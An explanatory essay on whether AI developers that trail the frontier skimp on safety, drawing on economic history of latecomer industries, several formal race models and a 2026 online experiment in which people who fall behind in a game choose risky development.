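# Latecomer AI developers, leapfrogging and safety: what earlier industries and current evidence show

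## Latecomers, leapfrogging and the question about safety

In economic history and the study of innovation, a latecomer is a firm or country that enters an industry after others already lead it, and with less capability than the leaders. Economists have studied latecomers since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to learn why only a few overtake the leaders. In artificial intelligence, latecomers are developers whose models trail the frontier, meaning the most capable technology that exists at a given date. Such a developer can copy, buy or skip a good deal of what the leaders paid to discover. One could make two quite different guesses about what it then does about safety.

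The pessimistic guess is that a latecomer will cut corners on safety. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and fixing faults before release both take time, and a company that is already behind may feel it has none to spare. Many formal models of technology races rest on the same intuition.

The optimistic guess starts from the fact that safety methods are knowledge too. Someone had to find out, by trial and sometimes by accident, which tests catch a fault and which protections hold. A newcomer can read the results without repeating the failed attempts, and adopt in its first year methods that took the leaders ten years to develop.

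Each of these guesses could be right for some safety measures. A developer might inherit one protection for free and drop another. The economics of catching up helps to work out which protections are inherited and which are dropped, although it mainly covers output, income and market share rather than accidents.

### The advantages of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron thought Marx was at best half right that the advanced industrial country shows the backward one a picture of its own future. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that backwardness itself can make a country industrialise quite differently from its forerunners. Economists now call the favourable part of that difference the advantages of backwardness. *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin, 2016) describes two of these advantages. The latecomer can borrow from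 a large backlog of other people's innovations, and it can install the newest technology without resistance from users of the old one.

Both latecomer advantages carry over fairly naturally to safety. The backlog of existing methods that a latecomer can adopt includes safety methods as well as production methods, and a firm with no old plant has nothing to refit.

Late industrialisers also lacked things that the early ones had, such as capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs. Gerschenkron's central claim was that they found substitutes. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, describes a gradation: Britain could industrialise guided by the market, Germany relied on large banks to raise the money, and Russia, further behind, relied on the state. Late industrialisation tended to come in a sudden spurt, with large plants and more emphasis on producers' goods than on consumers' goods.

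People who cite Gerschenkron as an optimist tend to leave out the hardship that came with the spurt. Two of the six propositions that Lin reproduces are that the more backward the country, the heavier the pressure on its people's consumption and the more coercive the institutions that steered capital into industry. Latecomers could borrow technology cheaply, but the burden of industrializing in a hurry was heavy and often fell on people who had not chosen it. This is not evidence about safety, but it suggests that the two guesses can both be true of a single latecomer.

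### Why borrowing is harder than it looks

Few poor countries have closed the gap with rich ones, so backwardness is not simply an advantage. Lin finds that, among economies with data for all of 1950 to 2008, only 28 raised their income per head by more than ten percentage points relative to that of the United States. South Korea rose from 9 per cent of the American level to 63 per cent. More than a dozen others fell by a similar margin, and at the end of the period over 80 per cent of the world's countries still had half the American level or less. Fishlow makes a related criticism of Gerschenkron, who treated Austria as a failure but never made failures central to his theory.

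The growth economist Moses Abramovitz wrote that backward countries can grow faster than advanced ones "provided their social capabilities are sufficiently developed" to exploit what the leaders already use. Howitt and Mayer quote him at the start of a paper on income differences between countries.

For firms, the standard version of this condition is absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. As an illustration, they cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood what programming concepts were for.

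Research inside a firm therefore produces new findings and also keeps the firm able to use findings from elsewhere. A company that does no research of its own saves less than it expects to, because it also loses some of its ability to copy. It cannot easily buy that ability later. Cohen and Levinthal point out that much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and problems, which new staff learn only by working there.

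In a fast-moving field, the result can be what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in an area no longer understands the signals that the area has become important, so it sees no reason to invest. Meanwhile, the cost of getting back in rises. They also note the irony that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to judge what absorptive capacity is worth.

Cohen and Levinthal were writing about commercial innovation, so applying their argument to safety is an extrapolation, but the intuitive judgement they describe seems at least as necessary there. A developer that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities might read a leader's published procedure and not understand why many of the steps matter. It might also run the test badly and be wrongly reassured when the model passes. Cohen and Levinthal also expect firms with modest absorptive capacity to react to failures instead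 of looking ahead, which for safety would mean adopting a protection after an accident. A latecomer could make these mistakes without being reckless, because it might not know what it is leaving out.

Cohen and Levinthal say, however, that a firm's own research adds nothing to its capacity to absorb outside knowledge if the firm can use that knowledge without special expertise. Some AI technology comes close to that case, since anyone with suitable computers can download a finished model and run it, although testing the model still takes expertise.

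### Windows of opportunity and three paths

Gerschenkron's latecomers borrowed mature technology. *Economics of technological leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) traces the next step in the theory to Carlota Perez and Luc Soete, who in 1988 considered what latecomers could do with technology that was still new. They saw three advantages for a newcomer. Nobody yet produces on a large scale, so the newcomer faces no rival with low unit costs. No firm dominates, and people with the right training can acquire the knowledge. The leaders have also sunk money into the old technology, which gives them a reason to stay with it. Perez and Soete called such a period, when barriers to entry fall, a window of opportunity.

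Lee extends the idea beyond technology. A change in demand can also open a window, even in a slump, when equipment sells cheaply and weak firms give up assets. Governments can open one too, by regulating or supporting entrants differently from incumbents.

High-definition television is an example of latecomers catching up with a leader. Japanese firms built the first system in the late 1980s, using analogue technology. In 1990 an American company demonstrated that digital television was possible, and a South Korean consortium that had been looking at the Japanese approach switched to digital. The United States had not yet settled on a digital standard, so the consortium assigned different companies to follow different candidates. Japan's government tried to move its industry to digital in 1994, but firms that had invested heavily in analogue stifled the attempt.

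Leapfrogging means skipping a stage that the leaders went through, or overtaking them by a different technical route. Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, studied six Korean industries and found three patterns:

- **Following the leader's path.** The latecomer takes up the leaders' older technology, usually at a low price, and sells at the cheap end of the market. Korean makers of consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools did this. Lee and Lim do not count it as leapfrogging.
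- **Skipping stages.** The latecomer stays on the leaders' path but goes past the older generations to the one they now use. Lee and Lim put Korean memory chips and cars here. The difficulty, as Lee notes, is that the leaders may refuse to sell or license it.
- **Creating a new path.** The latecomer commits to an emerging technology before the leaders do. The Korean case is the mobile phone standard CDMA. The government made it a national project in 1989, over strong reservations from telephone companies and from manufacturers such as Samsung and LG, because following an established standard seemed to guarantee that the gap would never close.

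Even the path-creators relied on foreign technology. Korea developed its CDMA system with Qualcomm, the American company that had initiated the technology. Lee and Lim conclude from cases like this, contrary to Perez and Soete, that Korean firms entered these industries more through collaboration with foreign companies than through knowledge they had generated at home.

The three paths lead to different expectations about safety, even before we consider what the latecomer wants. A firm that follows the old path gets technology with well-known faults and the remedies others have found, though some of those remedies may be out of date. A firm that skips stages gets the current protections if they are part of what it buys. A firm that creates a new path inherits the least, because it meets hazards that nobody has recorded yet. Lee describes emerging technology as neither stable nor reliable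 in its early years.

Lee also thinks latecomers have more reason than leaders to gamble on such technology, since they have less invested in the alternative. The gambles Lee has in mind are commercial. The firm may choose the wrong technology, or find no first market for the right one, and the losses then fall on the firm and whoever financed it, often the state. Lee's claim resembles the pessimistic guess about safety but differs from it, because a gamble with safety can impose losses on people who had no part in the decision.

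### The AI latecomers at the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead AI development at the end of 2026. The most prominent latecomers are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which trail by some months. They are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Western latecomers include Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, both founded in 2023. Meta is a less clear case because it had run a large AI laboratory for about a decade before it released its first Llama language model in 2023. It entered this contest late, but with a great deal of absorptive capacity.

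Mistral's founders brought knowledge with them from Google DeepMind and Meta. This suggests a limit to Cohen and Levinthal's warning that a firm cannot simply hire absorptive capacity. The warning applies best to an established company with its own routines, and a start-up has few. People who move this way may not bring their old employers' safety practices, though, because those practices may depend on teams and rules that stay behind.

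Chinese developers work under different laws from American ones, and under American restrictions on the chips they can buy. If a Chinese latecomer publishes fewer safety tests than Anthropic, the cause might be its late position or its legal environment, and the comparison alone cannot show which. Comparing xAI with OpenAI gives better evidence about lateness because both are American, though with so few companies, a single founder's character can outweigh every other factor.

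Latecomers can also become incumbents. In Lee's account of the mobile phone industry, the Finnish company Nokia was a challenger when it displaced Motorola in 1998, but had become the incumbent by the time Samsung and Apple displaced it in 2012.

### Who bears the harm, and what comes with the technology

A latecomer's incentive to be careful depends a good deal on who gets hurt when its product fails. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer notices, complains and may go to a competitor. A latecomer has to win customers away from firms they already trust, so being late could even improve safety for this kind of harm. That happens only if buyers can see the fault and a low price does not make up for it.

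Workers and neighbours are in a weaker position than customers. People who live beside a factory did not choose its product and cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. They rely on the law, a union or the threat of a lawsuit for protection. A latecomer will probably do roughly what local authorities enforce, so where it operates should matter more than when it entered the industry.

Shared harm falls on rivals and outsiders as well as on the developer that caused it, as it would if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The developer pays for precautions against such harm but gets only a small part of the benefit. This is also true of leaders, so every developer has a reason to do too little. The pessimistic guess about latecomers further assumes that being behind makes a developer value speed more, and so skimp on precautions more than a leader would.

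Safety measures also differ in whether they come with the technology. A latecomer gets a built-in measure when it copies or buys the technology. CDMA used radio frequencies more efficiently than its rivals and also, according to Lee, offered greater security in voice transmission. Korea would have got that security with the standard even if no one there had cared about eavesdropping. An add-on measure costs extra, and a firm can leave it out without losing performance. One example is a chimney filter, since the factory produces just as much without it. Another is testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

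Latecomers would probably resemble leaders in their built-in measures, whatever their motives. Their add-on measures depend on both motives and absorptive capacity, and the pessimistic guess is most likely to be right where an add-on guards against shared harm. The distinction is somewhat less clear in AI. When a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the training changes the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the protection. But the next developer can train it away, and faults in the parameters are passed on in the same way.

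A latecomer may look careless compared with today's leader but careful compared with that leader when its models were only as capable as the latecomer's are now, because safety methods have improved since then. People who hold the optimistic guess tend to make the second comparison and people who hold the pessimistic one the first, so they can disagree even when they accept the same facts. For shared harm, it is usually more informative to compare the latecomer's protections with what its own models can do, since a protection that was adequate for a weaker model may not be adequate for a stronger one.

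## What formal models predict about a trailing developer

The guess that a trailing developer will cut corners usually rests on the idea of a race, which several researchers have modelled mathematically. A formal race model specifies the competitors, the choices open to each, and how much each one values every possible outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own. Such a model makes clear which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but it is not evidence about real companies. Even models that all assume self-interested competitors produce different results on whether the trailing developer is the dangerous one.

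### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Because safety is subtracted from capability, every safety measure in this model is an add-on that slows the team down.

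A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Say the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, so its expected value from winning is about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by competing. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety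 falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 per cent.

The latecomer in this example raises the risk without building anything dangerous itself. It gets close enough to threaten the leader, who then drops precautions to stay ahead.

The pessimistic guess that weaker teams skimp more on safety is more accurate when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams at full enmity, each team's safety is half its capability (as long as that is less than 1), so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. But the stronger team still wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a weak team's carelessness matters only when all the teams are weak.

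Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas put the risk of disaster at zero in that case, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information has mixed effects on states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, public information was less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead almost settles the outcome.

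The main weakness of the 2013 model for studying latecomers is that it covers only a single race. It assumes that no team learns or copies anything and that whatever the losing teams build does no harm. A real latecomer can release a dangerous AI system a year after the leader and still hurt people.

### Laggards that give up and laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time and in which either side can cause the disaster. Two rival states are trying to master a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. Their knowledge grows during the race, and the one behind may catch up. At each step, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a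 state its best chance of victory, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

If the laggard is not very capable, or if hostility between the two states is only moderate, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close behind, it is willing to cut corners for a chance of winning.

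A simplified version of the choice shows why both conditions matter. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's victory 1 − e, where e is the laggard's enmity towards the rival. Assume that the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it gambles, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability q, and otherwise loses. Gambling has the higher expected value whenever e is greater than q/(p + q). If a gamble has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a laggard close enough to have a 30 per cent chance of winning will gamble at any enmity above 0.25, while one with only a 5 per cent chance will gamble only if enmity is above 0.67. The full model favours caution more than this version does, because a laggard that waits may still catch up.

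The condition also assumes that the laggard suffers from the disaster it causes. If the damage falls on outsiders and leaves the laggard no worse off than losing would, any chance of winning makes the gamble worthwhile for the laggard.

Stafford and colleagues also contradict the 2013 model on catching up. When the laggard is capable and hostile, drawing level lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can then compete using technology it understands better. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up can raise the risk, because only then is the laggard willing to deploy at all. Helping a latecomer close the gap could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are to each other and how far behind the latecomer is.

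These models describe states, and it is not obvious what enmity means for a company. It could mean how much losing would harm the company. A start-up that will run out of money if it comes second might behave like a hostile state even if it doesn't dislike its rivals, while a company with other profitable businesses can wait.

### Safer technology and riskier use

A driver who wears a seat belt may drive faster, which offsets part of the protection. Economists call this risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer helps less than expected and can even do harm.

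Suppose two developers can each release either a powerful system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster or a modest one with a 2 per cent chance, and both choose the modest one. A new safety method then halves the risk of the powerful system to 10 per cent. If that makes the powerful system worth releasing, each developer may switch for fear that the other will. The safety method would then have raised the risk of each release from 2 to 10 per cent. A method that cut the risk of the powerful system to 1 per cent would leave everyone safer even after the switch. If both developers had been releasing the powerful system all along, either method would have reduced the risk.

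Trager, Bova and colleagues' *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) lets people vary the assumptions of a related model. According to an accompanying post, Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough, but an increase in total risk requires restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. The seat-belt pattern, where people lose only some of the benefit, seems a more reasonable default.

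Risk compensation suggests that whether inherited safety methods make a developer safer depends on how much risk it was already taking, so the optimistic guess about latecomers may not always hold. Modeling Cooperation point out that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can and have no room to take further risks. A more careful company might respond to a small safety improvement by releasing a more powerful system. Free safety knowledge could therefore do the most good at a reckless latecomer, provided that the latecomer uses it, which is much less certain for an add-on safety measure than for a built-in one.

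### Learning from a rival's failures

None of these race models includes a benefit from being late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds one by letting a firm that waits see what happens to its rival's product.

Their model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is either safe or unsafe, and at the start neither firm knows which. If a firm releases its product in the first period, everyone learns whether its technology is safe. If it waits, it can run a private test that sometimes detects an unsafe technology and never flags a safe one. The two firms' risks can be correlated, because many AI systems derive from the same few underlying models and may share their faults.

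Suppose each technology has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, the test catches half of the unsafe ones, and the correlation is 0.6. The formulas in the paper then give the following estimates for a firm that waits and gets a clean test result:

| What the rival did in the first period | Chance that the waiting firm's own technology is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Also waited | 18 per cent |
| Released a product that proved safe | 6 per cent |
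| Released a product that proved unsafe | 56 per cent |

The rival's failure outweighs the firm's own clean test. If the correlation were zero, the rival's experience would not affect the estimate, which would stay at 18 per cent in every case. A latecomer therefore learns most from a leader whose technology resembles its own. Lee and Lim's path-creating latecomers, who commit to a new technology before the leaders do, would have few such leaders to learn from.

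The first-mover advantage weakens the case for waiting. In the model, a firm that releases a safe product in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI: early users supply data that improves the product, a company with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, and customers find it costly to switch. If the advantage is large enough, both firms release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting.

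Correlation between the two technologies' risks also makes this premature deployment more likely, even though it makes waiting more informative. Being first is most valuable when both technologies turn out to be safe, because only then is there a later rival to keep out of the market. With the numbers above, the chance that both are safe rises from 49 per cent if their risks are independent to 62 per cent if the correlation is 0.6.

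The opposite problem appears when private tests are poor. Each firm would like the other to release first so that it can learn from the result, and fewer products come out early than would maximise the firms' joint profit. The economists call this insufficient entry, but they are judging it only by profit. When the potential harm to society is large, they find that it is usually best for neither firm to release in the first period. For a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the perceived chance of danger is fairly low and wait for each other when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither firm releases in the first period, which is also what they would choose if they acted together.

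The two firms in this model start from the same position, so the one that releases second has chosen to wait. An AI latecomer usually releases second because its systems are not yet good enough, so it can learn from the leader without choosing to wait. But it can do so only if the leader's failures become public. In the model, test results stay private and only a release reveals information.

The model also assumes that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. This is roughly true of an AI model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. And if the first failure were a large enough catastrophe, nobody would be able to benefit from the lesson.

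### More competitors and a common danger

A latecomer can make the AI race riskier by adding a competitor, even if it is as careful as everyone else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows.

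When there are more than a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms it can also make the race safer, because they have more to spend on both speed and safety. A poorly funded latecomer might therefore become safer with more funding, if it doesn't have too many rivals.

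Game theorists have also asked whether firms could slow down without a government telling them to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily in the background. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood rises as capability gets further ahead of safety research.

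When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a slower pattern that the paper calls pacing. At intermediate levels, either pattern is possible. Even under pacing, the follower always races. Only the leader pauses, once it is a certain distance beyond the safe level, and it waits until safety research or the follower catches up. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

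In the model, the follower races because racing raises its profits and adds no risk. Only the most capable system determines the danger, so the follower's systems don't affect it until the follower catches up with the leader. This amounts to assuming that a latecomer with a given capability is at least as well protected as the leader was at that level. The model therefore can't be used to test whether this is true, which is the central question about latecomers.

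### How long catching up takes

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader. The paper is mainly about agreements to pause AI development, but its calculation of catch-up time (how long a leader could halt before the follower drew level) applies more widely.

Call the gap in capability G. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a share, d, of whatever gap is left. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a monthly rate of

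a + dG.

The part from research stays constant. The part from diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less and less left to copy.

To find when the gap reaches zero, it helps to add the constant a/d to it. The sum, G + a/d, shrinks in proportion to its own size at the rate d. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, then after t months

G + a/d = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt).

The follower draws level when G is zero and only a/d remains on the left. Calling that moment T* and rearranging gives

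e^(dT*) = 1 + dG₀/a.

The fraction dG₀/a compares progress from diffusion with progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Gan calls it u. Taking logarithms,

T* = ln(1 + u)/d.

If the follower had been keeping pace six months behind the leader and u is 3.9, diffusion supplied 3.9/4.9 of its progress, or about 80 per cent. To stay six months behind, diffusion must have moved it forward by about 13 per cent of the gap each month. Since ln(4.9) is 1.59, the follower needs 1.59/0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up once the leader stops. The leader can therefore stop for about twice the length of its lead before it is caught. The follower closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, and by the end it is moving at only a fifth of its original speed.

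A leader that slowed down instead of stopping would keep some lead as long as it progressed at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With these numbers, that minimum speed is also about a fifth of the leader's original speed.

Gan inferred the 80 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not measure how much anyone copies. The scenario has a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, and Gan worked backwards to the amount of diffusion that would make them consistent. The result depends heavily on the lead, which people can only estimate roughly. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead only 58 per cent.

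The follower's own resources also matter a great deal. In a fuller version of Gan's model, where progress accelerates, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity similarly holds that a firm's own research still matters when most of its progress comes from outside, but the mechanism is different. They would expect a follower with no research of its own to struggle to copy, whereas in Gan's equation it would copy just as easily.

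### Whether the follower is safer at the same capability

If most of a latecomer's capability comes from the leader, it matters whether safety knowledge comes too. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Each developer has a stock of safety knowledge, S, and the hazard at any level of capability is multiplied by e^(−S), which is 1 when S is zero. Equal additions to S cut the remaining hazard by the same proportion, so it never reaches zero.

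Suppose a leader and a follower start on the same date with no safety knowledge. The leader adds 0.086 to its stock every month and reaches a dangerous capability after 12 months. The follower reaches the same capability six months later, so it has had 18 months to learn.

| Developer | Months of learning | Knowledge gained per month | Share of the original hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
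| Leader | 12 | 0.086 | 0.36 |
| Follower learning at half the leader's rate | 18 | 0.043 | 0.46 |
| Follower learning at the leader's full rate | 18 | 0.086 | 0.21 |

If the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, it is about 29 per cent more dangerous than the leader was with the same capability. At the leader's full rate, it is about 40 per cent less dangerous. The same equation can therefore support either guess about latecomers, depending on how fast the follower learns. In this example, the follower breaks even at two thirds of the leader's rate, because 18 months at that rate equal 12 months at the full rate. A follower 12 months behind would need only half the leader's rate, since it would have had twice as long to learn as the leader had.

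The follower benefits from being late only if it spent the extra months learning. If it started six months after the leader, it too would have had 12 months to learn by the time it reached the same capability. At the full rate, its hazard would then be 0.36 of the original, the same as the leader's, and at the half rate it would be 0.60. A company founded late has to study work that others did before it existed, and how quickly it can do so depends on its absorptive capacity.

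Gan assumed the half rate for the follower rather than measuring it, and the catastrophe figures are also illustrative. The model starts from a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and 0.086 is the value at which a strict safety regime lowers that chance to 40 per cent. The ratios between leader and follower are more useful than the absolute risks, but they also depend on the 0.086 value.

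Another limitation of Gan's equation is that a developer that knows how to prevent a failure always prevents it. A real developer might know how to test a model for dangerous abilities but skip the test because a rival is about to release something. The race models include that decision but leave out how each developer builds up safety knowledge, which Gan's equation covers. A latecomer could learn about safety as fast as the leader and still be more dangerous because it does not use what it knows.

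### The quantities behind the disagreement

A narrower gap between developers can reduce or improve safety. It makes the leader less careful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable and hostile laggard becomes safer by closing the gap. The effect of the gap also depends on how predictable the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula in which the laggard's chance of winning depends on the gap divided by technological uncertainty. If both sides pause, the laggard wins 27 per cent of the time when the gap equals the uncertainty, and 5 per cent of the time when the gap is three times the uncertainty. With the paper's usual safety level for racing and an uncertainty of 0.1, racing against a paused leader would raise those chances to 62 and 18 per cent, so the closer laggard gains much more by racing.

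**Hostility**, meaning how much a developer fears losing, determines whether that gain is worth the danger. It is probably the hardest quantity to observe, since companies and governments have reasons to hide it. Experimenters can at least put people behind in a game and see how they act, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

First-mover advantage determines whether it makes sense for a developer to wait and learn from a rival. For a latecomer, only the advantage still available should matter. If the leaders have already locked in most customers, a latecomer gains little by hurrying. If the next advance could reopen the market, as in Lee's windows of opportunity, it has a strong reason to rush when the technology is least understood.

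The models differ most in their assumptions about **how safety knowledge spreads**. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a single level of safety covers both firms, while in Gan's the follower learns at half speed. The spread of capability has different effects, and more of it is not always worse. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three racing companies would complete in 18 months a stretch of development that would take them 69 months under a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the longer pace without the rule, because none could get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, so a latecomer can copy enough capability to keep the race close while learning too little about safety to handle what it has copied.

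## What an experiment found about people who fall behind

In race models, each side works out its best move and plays it. Real people may not do this, so Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid several hundred people to race each other in a simple game. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The evidence that players copied a rival's risky moves is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that falling behind led them to play unsafely, as the title claims.

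### How the game worked

The players came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each played a company and faced one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

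Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little in each round, and choosing Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, so losers kept their earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

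The payoff formulas in the paper give the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60 per cent | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90 per cent | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice against both Safe and Unsafe rivals. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the rival. Both players would do much better if they both stayed Safe, but someone who stays Safe against an Unsafe rival ends up with almost nothing.

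### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race. Matching the rival is the best reply in the table at either level of risk, which perhaps makes the first result less surprising.

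The experimenters added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so the groups differed in more than their level of risk. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe was not statistically significant.

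### Copying a rival and falling behind

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Such exploratory analysis is a reasonable way to find ideas, but any pattern it finds needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the two fullest regressions, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That regression gives each pair its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that were more aggressive throughout. Still, people often copy each other's last move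 in repeated games like this one, and these players usually had a good reason to.

The evidence on falling behind is harder to interpret because the estimated effect of a player's position depends on what both players had just done. The table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step a player was ahead, first in the regression that adjusts for the player's first-round choice and then in the one that does not.

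| Last round | Adjusting for first choice | Not adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26 per cent | −21 per cent |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8 per cent | −4 per cent |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19 per cent | +23 per cent |
| Both Unsafe | +23 per cent | +28 per cent |

Only the top row clearly fits the paper's title, and its result is significant with the adjustment (p = 0.048) but not without it (p = 0.113). The other rows are sums of the published coefficients, and the paper does not test those sums. They suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when ahead. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect for all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but this result is not significant.

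Falling behind may still have an effect. The only way to get ahead in this game is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival, so the players in front tend to be those who prefer Unsafe. Comparing them with the players behind mixes the effect of position with the effect of that preference, which could hide a real fear of falling behind. Adjusting for each player's first choice partly separates the two. Randomly assigning who starts behind would separate them much better, but everyone in this experiment started level.

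Even if trailing players do choose Unsafe more often, the rules of the game could explain it without fear playing any part. A player who is certain to lose cannot suffer a setback, and earns an extra 1.4 units a round by choosing Unsafe. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model of how strategies spread, the best strategy when the maximum risk is 90 per cent is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind to the end and never faces the risk.

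### What the game leaves out

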